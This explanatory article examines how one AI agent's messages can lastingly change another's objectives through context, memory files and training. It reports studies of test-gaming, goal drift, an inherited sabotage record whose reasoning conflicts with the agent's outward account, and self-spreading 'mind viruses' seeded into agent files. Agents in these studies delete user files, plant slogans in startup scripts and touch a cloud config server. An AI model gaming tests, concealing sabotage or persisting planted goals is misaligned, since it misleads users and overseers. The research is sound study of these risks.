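# How exchanges between AI agents could lastingly change an AI system's objectives

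## Where an AI agent's objectives are held and what makes a change last

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so it can use tools, read and write files, and send messages until it finishes a task. Agents increasingly work alongside other agents, exchanging messages, editing the same files and keeping notes that they reread days later. Because language models respond to the text they receive, one agent can change another's behavior, much as a user can. The effect often ends with the conversation, but if it lasts, an AI system could keep pursuing something that neither its developers nor its users asked for. Whether it lasts depends on where in the system its objectives are held and on what the system saves.

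In a hypothetical case, agent A is writing a function that calculates delivery charges, and a test file checks the function on three addresses. Agent B, which is working on the same project, sends A a message arguing that passing the test matters more than correct code, since nobody will look at anything except the test result. A had been working out the general pricing rule, but it now writes a function that recognises the three addresses and returns the expected numbers. The test passes, but every other customer will get a wrong price.

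### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a model. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same in ordinary use, however many conversations it has. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines the model as something that takes in text and puts out text, with no memory between calls and no loop, so it stops after answering one prompt.

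The model's input at any moment is a single stretch of text called the context. It usually starts with a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built or runs the agent), followed by the user's request, messages from other agents, tool outputs and the model's own earlier replies. Tools are functions the model can call, such as web search, email or running code. Ordinary software, called the harness or scaffold, assembles the context, calls the model, carries out its tool calls and saves data to disk. A session is one continuous run, from an opening prompt until the harness clears the context.

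That leaves persistent memory, which is text or data that an agent saves in one session and can read in later ones. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, describes a typical set of files in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program: SOUL.md for the agent's personality and values, AGENTS.md for its operating rules, MEMORY.md for long-term notes, and dated daily logs, from which the agent occasionally promotes items to MEMORY.md. All of these files are plain text that the agent can edit. The lab's rule of thumb for these agents is "If it's not in a file, it didn't happen." Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, distinguishes CLAUDE.md files, which people write to instruct the agent, from "auto memory", which is notes that the agent writes for itself.

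### What decides the next action

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, treats each action of an agent as a random draw from a policy, a rule that gives every possible action a probability. The probabilities depend on the task and on the agent's internal state, which Tallam divides into five layers. Three inputs are enough here:

$$a \sim \pi_w(\cdot \mid m, c)$$

Agent A draws its next action $a$ from a distribution that depends on its weights $w$, its saved state $m$ (notes, instruction files, stored tools) and its current context $c$. Because the draw is random, A might occasionally game a test without any message from agent B. The claim that B changed A therefore means that B changed how often A takes certain actions over many runs.

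Even with $w$ fixed, different text in $m$ and $c$ can produce behaviour that favours quite different things. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer one explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters from its first round of training, on large amounts of text, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, B can change A's behaviour without teaching it anything. The model can presumably already simulate a careless contractor who games tests, and B's message makes A more likely to act like one. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026) note in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* that an agent's goals can be held in weights, context or external memory. A's original preference for correct code may come partly from training and partly from a line in AGENTS.md, in which case it has no single location.

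Saved state mostly affects an agent's behavior by being loaded into the model's context. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, call the model stateless because it receives only its current input, so the software has to rebuild anything lasting about the agent from outside records each time. They distinguish an item that is merely stored from one that is active, meaning present in a way that can affect the next output. For example, a privacy rule in a memory store has no effect until something loads it. Some saved state doesn't depend on the context. A setting that switches off a tool works whether or not it appears there, and a saved script runs as written.

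B's message enters $c$ as soon as A receives it. It reaches $m$ only if A writes something down or the software makes a record, and it reaches $w$ only if somebody later trains on a log of the exchange or of what A did afterwards. Updating a system from its experience while it is in use, through saved text or through weights, is called continual learning. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, lists three kinds of memory that could support it: managing the context, searching a store of past material, and further training. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, describe a version that does not change the weights. After a task, one procedure logs lessons, and a second promotes some of those lessons into the agent's instruction files, memory or tools.

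### Tests for a lasting change

An objective is what an agent's choices consistently favour across situations, so observing those choices is a better way to identify it than asking the agent what it values. A logical reason, given by Perrier and Bennett, is that each of an agent's commitments can be active at some moment during a stretch of work without all of them ever being active together. For example, A can tell a questioner that it cares about correct code and, an hour later, write the delivery function with only B's argument in its context.

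Yoshizawa and Kanai propose a more demanding check. Researchers would look for a commitment from earlier interaction in new choices, where no current instruction calls for it and acting on it means giving something up. They would then remove the commitment and see whether the choices change. For A, this would require tasks where passing the test differs from getting the code right, including some where gaming the test takes extra work.

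Using these tasks, an experimenter first measures how often A games tests with its original files and no message from B, then adds the message and measures again. Suppose the rate rises from 2 per cent to 60. The experimenter then clears the context and gives A the tasks in a new session. If the rate returns to 2 per cent, B caused a transient shift, which disappeared with the context. If the rate stays up, with no trace of the exchange in the prompt except what the system itself saved, the change is lasting. It may still be narrow, so the experimenter also replaces the delivery-charges task with others, such as a data-cleaning script or a report that has to satisfy a checklist. A rise confined to the delivery project looks more like a remembered fact about that project than an objective. Finally, the experimenter restores the original saved files. If the rate drops, the change was held in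 $m$. If it doesn't, something has altered $w$.

Tallam points out that the result of the last step is known in advance if the agent's weights haven't changed and the provider's model keeps no state between calls. Restoring the original prompt and emptying the memory then produces exactly the input that the untouched agent would have had, so no difference can remain apart from sampling noise. An experimenter learns more by removing only some of the changes. In a small experiment, Tallam restored an agent's original self-description but left the notes it had gathered under an edited one, and about two-thirds of the behavioural shift stayed. Tallam also warns, of a follow-up pilot, that extra text of almost any kind can change a model's answers. A careful comparison would therefore test replacing A's suspect notes with neutral ones of similar length, as well as deleting them.

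Das and colleagues test whether saved updates cause later failures by comparing an agent that was allowed to save updates with an otherwise identical agent that was not. Both agents face the same later task. The researchers attribute a failure to the updates only if the second agent stays safe and a judge can trace the failure to something the first agent saved. They also turn off saving during these later tasks so that the test itself doesn't change the agent.

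### What is left of B's message

If the session ends and A has saved no notes, nothing of B's argument remains in A. Each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context, according to Anthropic's documentation. The delivery function is still in the project, though. A later session may open it, find three addresses and three numbers, and write the next function the same way without knowing B's reasons. In Hermes, another agent program, the user can choose whether a change lasts beyond the session. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains that a temporary personality applies to one session and changes no file, while a saved memory is added to the system prompt from the next session onward.

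When a long task overflows the context, the software compacts it, replacing the full context with a summary so that the run can continue. B's argument may survive intact, be dropped, or shrink to "priority: get tests passing", with no mention of B, in which case A has little to distinguish it from something the user wanted. In Claude Code, an instruction given only in conversation can be lost during compaction, whereas the software rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk. It also reloads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, starting with the most recently modified, according to Anthropic's account of the context window. The file containing the gamed function would probably be one of them, so the example could return even if the argument had been lost. All of this still lasts only until the session ends.

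In OpenClaw, B's claim can pass from $c$ to $m$ without B asking for it or the user knowing. Shortly before compaction, the software instructs the agent to write lasting notes to disk, and the user sees neither the instruction nor the reply. According to OpenClaw's *Silent turns and the memory flush*, with a context of 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), this note-writing can begin at 20,576 tokens and compaction at 24,576. The feature is on by default but does not run where the agent has only read access to its workspace.

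Suppose the resulting private note reads "On this project, passing tests is what counts." Its effect depends on when it is loaded back into the context. At the start of every session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's note index, whichever is less, and the agent opens the more detailed notes when it needs them. The files stay until the user or the agent edits or deletes them. Larger memories depend on retrieval, an automatic search that puts the entries most similar to the current task into the context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an influential design that also weighs how recent and how important each memory is. Retrieval makes a note's effect patchy. In a comment on Herd's essay, the writer Gwern observed that ChatGPT's memory either had something from another session or didn't, with nothing in between, as one would expect if a search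 either fetches a snippet or misses it. So A might game tests on jobs that resemble the delivery project but not on others.

An instruction file removes that element of luck because the software loads it at the start of every session, either in the system prompt or, with CLAUDE.md, directly after it. If A copies B's principle into such a file, the principle becomes one of the agent's standing instructions and is present for every task, including those that have nothing to do with delivery charges. Some agents are explicitly allowed to make edits like this. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes the line "This file is yours to evolve" and an instruction to tell the user about any change. The agent may edit that instruction too, since it is in the same file. However, Anthropic describes its own instruction files as context that the model tries to follow, with no promise of strict compliance,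 so a file can hold an objective that the agent doesn't act on.

If the principle is in a shared store (a memory, record or code repository that several agents read and write), it can affect agents other than A. Teams usually share project instructions through version control, and every member's agent then loads them. Agent C can therefore pick up the principle without exchanging a message with B. Wiping A's notes doesn't remove the principle from the shared store, and C may by then have copied it into its own notes.

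Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights using a chosen set of examples. If a developer builds that set from A's logs, the gamed function could be enough to have an effect even without B's message, provided something marked the function as a success because the test passed. Training makes similar output more likely and leaves no sentence that anyone could find and delete. Tallam distinguishes editing a self-description, which alters the instruction, from changing the weights, which alters what interprets the instruction. Every agent that runs on the new weights inherits the change, even if it starts with fresh context and empty files. However, a single exchange in a large training set may have no measurable effect.

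A company can also do the reverse and replace A's model while keeping the files. Yoshizawa and Kanai treat this as a case where the files' contents survive but may not keep the same role. The note's wording is unchanged, but it may influence the new model less or more than it influenced the old one.

### An objective, a belief, a habit or a role

Suppose A keeps gaming tests in new sessions and on new tasks. B may have given A a new objective, but other descriptions fit the same record.

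A may still want to give users what they need, but have come to believe that they need only a passing test. Herd argues that beliefs of this kind can matter a great deal once agents remember them. If an agent concluded that "people" includes some animals or AIs, and stored that conclusion, it would apply its old value of being helpful to people very differently, even though the value itself had not changed. The natural check for A is to tell it that real customers will pay these prices. If A accepts that and still games the test, a mistaken belief about the users' needs is no longer a good explanation.

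A may also have gamed the test out of habit, since its context may be full of gamed functions and language models tend to continue the patterns they find. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in the system prompt and then exposed them to competing pressures. Drift from the goal correlated with a growing susceptibility to pattern-matching as the context lengthened. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes a way to check whether an agent intends an outcome, which is to guarantee that outcome and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. A could be told that the test has already passed and that nothing it writes can make it fail. If A gamed the test in order to pass, it would no longer have a reason to, but if it was continuing a pattern, it would probably carry on.

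Or A may have taken B's message as a cue to play a part. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) put models into fictional scenarios, then told them "You can stop roleplaying now" and asked them about themselves. The models almost always went back to their ordinary identity. A system prompt stating that Google's model Gemini was Qwen, another company's model, was much harder to undo, and Smith and colleagues think it had changed what the model believed about itself. Asking Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. So if A drops the cynicism on request, it was probably playing a role, but if it doesn't, we still can't tell whether it was. A role can also produce the same wrong prices as an objective would if an instruction file renews it at the start of every session.

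More observation doesn't settle such questions, for a mathematical reason. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned the effects of both exactly. An observer sees all the outcomes, along with each patient's blood pressure. The AI then has to treat patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed value by another drug. The paper constructs two internal models of the world that both fit everything the observer has seen. In one, the second treatment now works for four patients in five and the first for one in five. In the other, the first works for four in five and the second for two in five. The AI has the same aim in both cases but would choose different treatments, and no amount of data from the old setting would show which one it will choose.

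A's record of gamed tests likewise fits several pairings of objective and belief, which predict different behaviour only in situations that nobody has yet tried. Varying the task, the facts and the drawbacks of each option rules out some pairings, but it is uncertain how many. Beliefs may be harder to infer than objectives. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), which tried to recover both from the behaviour of simulated agents, reports that motivations show up more directly in behaviour than belief systems do. Another option is to look inside the model, as *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) does in a small grid world where the best move is always known. It estimates the agent's beliefs from its internal activations and its preferences from its behaviour. In A's case, the equivalent would be to check whether the model represents the three-address function as wrong while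 writing it. If so, A isn't mistaken about the code, though it could still be mistaken about what the user wants.

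## Experiments in which nothing is saved after the conversation

Most experiments on how agents influence one another end with the conversation, saving nothing and leaving the weights unchanged. If Tallam's argument is right, clearing the context would then undo any change in the agent, which is probably why researchers rarely test whether it does. These experiments can still show how much another agent's text influences an agent while that text is in its context, and whether the agent pursues a new goal or only continues in the style of what it has read.

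### Customers that begin to talk like sellers

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had one agent buy from another in simulated hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts. Each agent had private instructions, its own tools and a scoring rule that the other couldn't see. The researchers paired 22 versions of the customer agent with each of three sellers, for 66 configurations, and ran more than 2,500 conversations. In many of them, the customer agent dropped its role and took up the seller's, which they call echoing. For example, one agent whose job was to buy battery cells sent the supplier a formal offer to sell 100,000 cells.

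A GPT-4o judge read each completed conversation and marked the first message, if any, that belonged to the other agent's role. Depending on the model, 5 to 70 per cent of conversations contained such a message. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, averaged 32.8 per cent, compared with 37.7 per cent for the other models, and more reasoning effort made no difference. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 91 per cent of 150 conversations. The exact rates are less certain than this agreement suggests, because GPT-4o flagged 28 per cent of conversations in a common sample, while GPT-4.1 flagged 46 per cent. On average, the first out-of-role message came at turn 7.6, in conversations that allowed each agent about 12 turns.

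Telling the customer agent that it represented only the customer's interests helped some models a little but left Gemini-2.5-Flash's echoing rate above 60 per cent. Requiring each agent to fill in a field stating its role with every message worked better, and echoing fell to about 9 per cent. Shekkizhar and colleagues could test this only on GPT and Sonnet models, because the Gemini 2.5 models couldn't combine the reply format with tools. The 9 per cent therefore excludes the worst-affected model and isn't comparable with the averages above. The researchers also tried appending a reminder of the agent's identity to its own last message every few turns, but this backfired. One customer agent wrote like hotel staff and then copied the reminder at the bottom of its message.

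A customer agent that starts offering help may be falling back on its usual role rather than copying the other agent, as the word "echoing" suggests. The researchers point out that training mostly casts models as assistants and service staff. Customer agents did echo more than sellers, which fits this explanation, but the comparison is skewed because the researchers chose sellers that rarely echoed. If this explanation is right, the assigned role wears off as the conversation goes on, and the other agent's messages don't supply a new aim.

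A customer agent that talks like the seller sometimes still gets the buyer a better deal. In one car sale, the dealer's agent asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer agent, speaking as if it were the dealer, offered a total of $35,000 with the camera included. The dealer's agent accepted, which saved the buyer $1,000. But in a hotel booking, an echoing customer agent agreed to pay $20 more for late checkout, which brought the price to $160. The paper's sample prompt sets a budget of $150, deducts a point for every extra dollar and gives three points for late checkout. If the agent had that prompt, adding late checkout left its own side 17 points worse off. The echoing rate counts both cases because the judge looked for changes of role, not bad deals.

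Shekkizhar and colleagues didn't clear an echoing agent's context and test it again. But every conversation started fresh from the original prompt, and echoing began late on average, so most of the agents that echoed were in role at the start.

### Taking over another agent's history

An agent can also receive a whole record of somebody else's work, for instance when software switches models halfway through a task. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied this using the simulated stock market from the forerunner of their paper, the work on goal drift by Arike and colleagues (2025). An agent manages a fund, and its system prompt tells it either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. The available stocks force a choice between the two. Meanwhile it receives messages pushing the other way, such as emails from stakeholders worried about pollution, and praise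 if it gives in. The researchers score drift at each step $t$ as

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal and $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in stocks that work against it. When the agent has invested everything, the score is just the share of the fund in the wrong stocks.

Over 30 steps of this pressure, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while every newer model stayed at or very near zero drift. The researchers then had the newer models continue one of GPT-4o-mini's drifting runs for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had both resisted the emails, generally moved further from the assigned goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably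 returned to zero drift. Because all the models continued the same run, some of the pattern may be peculiar to it.

Some of the drift seems to come from agents switching goals incompletely rather than adopting a new one. In a harder version of the experiment, the system prompt told the agent to cut emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. Most models that took over from GPT-4o-mini after the switch correctly put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the green ones they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required the agent to use the whole budget. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-mini drifted only when the prompt left that requirement out. Since stating the requirement was enough to prevent the drift, GPT-5-mini probably had the right goal even without it.

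In another test, after a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal but left the earlier steps in its context. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal. So for some models, correcting an agent's instructions partway through a session may not be enough to redirect it if its old work is still in the context.

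The size of the effect also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered after inheriting a drifting run under pressure, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably.

Menon and colleagues never cleared a drifted agent's history and then let it continue. Their closest comparison is their ordinary runs, which showed near-zero drift. But clearing the history would still leave the fund holding the wrong stocks, much as the gamed function stays in the project in the delivery-charges example. A useful further experiment would test whether a new agent that saw the holdings but not the history would sell those stocks.

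The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used the same kind of takeover with higher stakes in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, where four Claude models act as research agents inside an AI company. A separate model writes the start of an attempt to sabotage the research, including its reasoning. The evaluators cut this record off at various points and hand it to the model under test, which can correct the problem or carry on. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 in none. When the same models started the research themselves, the evaluators found no sabotage.

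In these scenarios the sabotage came from the inherited text, but the models differed in what they did with it. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage and the history included reasoning about it, the model's reasoning disagreed with its outward account of its work 65 per cent of the time. The figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5 to 8 per cent. If models concealed sabotage only by copying the record, those with similar records should have similar rates. UK AISI doesn't know what causes the gap. It also found that all four models could tell its scenarios from real use when asked, which makes low rates less reassuring. UK AISI doesn't report retesting a model that had continued the sabotage and then lost the history; the runs that started fresh are the closest comparison.

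### Influence passed from agent to agent

An influence that lasts only as long as an agent's context could still outlive a conversation if it passes to another agent before the conversation ends. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested this with an influence that a reader of the messages wouldn't notice. They told the first of six agents to favour a number that also happens to make that model more likely to name a certain animal as its favourite. Each agent then passed a message to the next in line, and the researchers discarded the few runs in which a message named the animal. Later agents still named that animal as their favourite more often than usual. The effect generally weakened along the line, and by the sixth agent it was distinguishable from the effect of random numbers for only some of the animals. A similar test of truthfulness, in a line of three agents,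 found a small but statistically clear difference.

These were small models, and each agent answered with the messages it had sent and received still in its context. The experiment therefore shows that a bias can spread without anybody stating it, and leaves open whether any of it would survive a new session. (Training on another model's outputs can also pass on hidden traits, but that route runs through the weights.)

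Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, came closer to testing a cleared context. They asked agents whether voters should recall each of 32 Taiwanese officials, on a scale from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). Every agent had the same official evidence, but the first also read ten social media comments, most of them in favour of recall. These moved its verdict by 0.171 on average. It passed its verdict and reasons, but not the comments, to a second agent, which passed its own verdict and reasons to a third. The shift shrank to 0.105 and then to 0.078, a fall of 54 per cent over two handoffs. When an agent received a verdict that differed from the one it would have reached on the evidence alone, it changed that verdict 42 per cent of the time, and on average moved about a quarter of the way back to the evidence-only verdict.

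The remaining influence passed mostly through the agents' reasons. Hsu and colleagues measured how far later agents drifted from the verdicts they gave on the evidence alone. This drift fell from 0.097 to 0.021 when agents passed on a verdict without its reasons, and was 0.067 when they passed on the reasons without a numerical verdict. Fewer than 5 per cent of the exposed agents' reasons repeated a claim from the comments, so comparing the texts would have revealed almost nothing. In the delivery-charges case, A's explanation of its code could influence another agent that never saw B's message, even if the explanation didn't repeat B's argument. However, an agent that never saw the original message is only a stand-in for one whose context has been cleared. A real test would clear the first agent's context completely and ask it again.

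The influence doesn't always fade. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a panel of agents making hiring decisions. For two rounds, the researchers gave one member a prompt containing a stereotype. The bias spread to the whole panel and stayed after they withdrew the prompt. The researchers write that even a brief disturbance can "permanently shift collective behavior", but permanently here means until the panel reaches its decision. The biased replies presumably stayed in view, which may explain why the bias lasted and why the result differs from that of the Taiwanese study, where each agent heard from one predecessor and had a full set of evidence to go back to. When Hsu and colleagues left the comments in front of every agent, more of the shift survived in that study too.

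### Continuing a pattern or pursuing a goal

A language model learns to predict what comes next in a text, and what comes next usually resembles what came before. If an agent finds thirty steps of green investing in its context, apparently written by itself, that is strong evidence about what sort of agent is writing. On the view of Marks and colleagues, that a model can simulate many characters, the context helps to determine which one it simulates. A toy calculation shows how this could make a customer agent change roles late in a conversation. Let $r$ be the customer's role, $s$ the seller's, and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ the exchanges so far. Then

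$$\frac{P(s \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(r \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \frac{P(s)}{P(r)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid s, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}{P(x_i \mid r, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}$$

Suppose the system prompt makes the customer's role 99 times as likely as the seller's at the start, and each exchange is twice as typical of a seller as of a customer. The odds still favor the customer's role by 99 to 64 after six exchanges, but they favor the seller's by 128 to 99 after seven. The numbers are invented, but the calculation fits the late onset of echoing. It also fits the success of the role field, which adds evidence for the right role at every turn. It fits less well with GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which seldom echoed but, when they did, did so around turn three or four.

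Measurements inside models also suggest that influence doesn't simply accumulate. In *The Assistant Axis*, a study with researchers from Anthropic, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 characters and recorded their internal activations (the numbers a model computes while producing text). They subtracted the average activation across the characters from the average when a model was behaving as the Assistant, its default persona, to get a direction $v$. The projection of any reply's activations $h$ onto $v$, written $\langle h, v\rangle$, measures how close the model is to that persona.

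Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. Help with coding or writing kept the models close to the Assistant, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them well away from it. The user's latest message predicted well where the next reply would fall ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but predicted poorly how far the model had moved since its previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). If each message added a push to the earlier ones, as in the toy calculation, the latest message should predict the movement better than the position. The models seem to have responded mainly to the latest message, although that message itself depends on how the conversation has gone. In these experiments, too, nobody cleared the context after the conversation and measured again.

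The position on this axis affects behaviour and doesn't merely reflect it. The researchers set a floor $\tau$ and adjusted the activations whenever a model fell below it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The second term is zero above the floor, so nothing changes there. Below the floor, the adjustment brings the model back up to $\tau$. With this adjustment, harmful answers to prompts that used role-play to get round a model's safeguards fell by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on tests of ability. Distance from the Assistant is not the same as an objective, since "angel" and "demon" are about equally far away but the demon gave more harmful answers.

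An objective should show up in situations unlike the one that produced it, but there is little evidence that the changes in these experiments do. Menon and colleagues ran the stock market and the emergency room as separate experiments, each with its own history. They didn't test whether a model that had drifted as a trader would also drift in the emergency room if it kept its trading history. Lu and colleagues ran a partly similar test, in which they gave a model a character and an unrelated question, then a harmful request. The further the model's first answer was from the Assistant, the more often it complied with the request (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). So a shift can carry over from one topic to another, but in this test the character came from a system prompt rather than from another agent's arguments.

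Pattern continuation is therefore the better explanation for most of the models. Agents that know the right goal and invest new money accordingly haven't obviously adopted another one, and it would be odd for a real change of goal to disappear when an agent has to state its role. Qwen3-235B's behavior is harder to explain this way, because it moved further from its assigned goal after taking over and also ignored a rewritten system prompt. Mythos Preview's concealment is also harder to explain. Either could come from an objective that lasts as long as the context does. An experimenter could test this by telling the agent that the inherited work was a mistake, or by penalizing it for continuing, and seeing whether it stops.

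### Repeated conversations in a simulated society

Agents that talk to a series of partners appear to change much less. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created about 1,200 personas from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. They gave each persona a position on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The personas argued in pairs about topics such as water limits for farmers, averaging about six conversations each. A judge model then compared the values each persona expressed in its first two conversations with those across its whole history. On the stricter of two measures, 1.9 per cent of personas drifted with GPT-4o, 3.9 per cent with Gemini-2.5-Flash and 6.4 per cent with Gemma-4-E4B.

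The comparison makes drift hard to see. The whole history includes the first two conversations, so about a third of the material is the same on both sides, and any change a partner caused in those conversations is treated as part of the starting point. By then, more than half of the personas were already failing to express their assigned values on the strict measure. Their partners may not have been the main reason. When Atif and colleagues removed the demographic details from a smaller set of personas, 71 per cent of the GPT-4o personas matched their assigned values, against 44 per cent in the full experiment. Many agents seem to have immediately adopted the values the model associated with their persona's age, country or job, and then kept them.

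Unlike the other experiments, this one saved something between conversations. After each discussion, the software wrote a summary for each persona and added it to that persona's later prompts. The summary covered the topic, how the discussion went, what the persona decided, any change of stance and the estimated effect on both value scales. The persona no longer had the dialogue itself, so if a partner's arguments caused any of the measured drift between conversations, they must have done so through these summaries. The researchers varied the model and the persona description but not the memory, so their results don't show whether the summaries helped to change the personas' values or keep them stable.

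## Experiments with notes and instructions that agents write for themselves

In the simulated society, the software decided what each persona remembered, but agents in programs like OpenClaw write their own files, so another agent can try to influence what they save. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents save an idea that another agent urges on them, and what happens to the idea afterwards. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents adopting it to pass it on, and they call an agent that has adopted one "infected".

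### A coding team with one persuasive member

In the first of their two settings, six agents work on a small software project for 30 turns each. Five of them take tasks from a queue, write and run code in a shared workspace, message one another privately and each keep a memory file. The sixth has a system prompt that commits it to a cause and tells it to win the others over. It can only send messages, so at first the cause has to spread through conversation. At the end, the five ordinary agents get an automated warning that their contexts are about to be wiped, and one last turn to save what is important to them.

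A judge model scores each final memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counts as infection. For a cause like whale welfare, an agent that retells a story about whales gets a 1. To get a 3, it has to add something of its own, such as a new argument or a plan for a conservation tool. The researchers first tried judging the whole transcript, but agents sometimes professed a cause in their messages without adopting it. Asking the agents questions afterwards didn't work either, because some models responded poorly to the sudden change of format.

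Two of the causes were fairly benign (whale welfare and AI welfare), and two were harmful (world dominance by a single country, and the supremacy of AI over humans). The researchers couldn't predict which wording would persuade other agents, so they had a language model, Kimi K2.5, revise a pool of drafts over about nine generations and kept the ones that spread best. The results therefore show the effect of carefully selected prompts, and a typical message would presumably have much less effect.

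The benign causes infected both of the main test models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, while the harmful ones generally infected only Gemini. In a comparison of more models, the AI supremacy cause also infected DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The AI welfare cause did not infect DeepSeek, though apparently only because DeepSeek failed to write to its memory file.

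Infected agents often changed what they worked on. In one run, Haiku agents wrote code for translating whale sounds and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because they had no email. Gemini agents that took up AI supremacy dropped their tasks and wrote manifestos, and some added the slogans to a startup script so that the slogans would reappear later. They also discussed converting or shutting out teammates that hadn't joined, even in pairs where both agents had started out uninfected. More serious actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, an agent sent a command to the configuration server of the cloud platform it was running on.

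The system prompt gave these agents some encouragement to write the cause down, since it told them to use the memory file throughout for observations, "ideas from teammates", and anything they would want a future self to know. The high bar for counting an agent as infected partly makes up for this. But the experiment ends once the judge has read the files, and nobody restarts an agent to see whether it reads its file and acts on it. Without that step, a memory file full of whale advocacy isn't evidence of a lasting change.

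In a second layout, the seeded agent could message only one teammate, who could then message the rest. Adoption was low, mainly because the cause failed to spread beyond that teammate. In the open layout, the seeded agent could keep messaging everyone, and it seems to have done much of the persuading itself.

### A chain of agents whose contexts are wiped

The second setting removes that constant reinforcement. Each agent has its own sandbox, which starts with an empty memory file and OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, an editable part of the system prompt. The researchers plant the idea only once, in the first agent's SOUL.md. Two agents then meet for ten turns each and may exchange messages or ignore each other. Afterward, the software clears their contexts but keeps their files. If the second agent's files now contain the idea, that agent meets a new one, and so on, with each meeting counted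 as one hop.

If every infected agent met several new ones, the number of meetings would soon become unmanageable, so the researchers fix the number of meetings per hop and divide them among the currently infected agents. With ten meetings and two infected agents, for example, each has five. The infection rate for a hop is the share of new agents that become infected. Agents that don't take up the idea drop out, so later hops use only versions of the idea that have already succeeded at least once.

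Because only files survive the wipe, any effect on an infected agent's next session counts as lasting. For the ideological causes, the researchers tested for such an effect by letting the agent look around its files and then asking it questions designed to draw out the ideology. In one question, they asked for tips on shutting down a fleet of outdated AI agents. An agent infected with the AI welfare idea replied that it was the wrong agent to ask and referred to the files it had just read. Its behavior had changed in a new situation, but the change was weaker than Yoshizawa and Kanai's test requires, because the agent gave up nothing by answering this way.

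The researchers also tested seeds meant to make agents take an action rather than adopt a belief. The four actions were creating a text file that advertises a cryptocurrency, altering the version-control program so that it silently marks files, deleting files from a user's home directory, and running an installation script from an unknown source. Using the same kind of search, the researchers found versions of all four seeds that spread on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Infection rates dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly level. A fifth seed, meant to make agents leak secrets, never spread on Haiku despite several attempts.

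Haiku refused every harmful ideology but agreed to delete a user's files. The successful seeds presented the action as helpful, and those that led to deletions described the files as clutter left behind by somebody else. An agent that believes this can delete the files while still wanting to look after its user. The lasting change could therefore be a false belief stored in a file, as in Herd's example of an agent that redefines "people". An experimenter could test this by telling the infected agent in a new session that the files belong to its current user and checking whether it still deletes them.

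### Why it matters which file holds the idea

Most infected agents in the action experiments saved the idea in SOUL.md, but about one in eight saved it somewhere else. The location made a large difference at the next hop.

| Where the carrier held the idea | New agent infected | Carrier failed to pass it on | New agent didn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, planted by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
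| SOUL.md, written by the agent | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files only | 17% | 68% | 14% |

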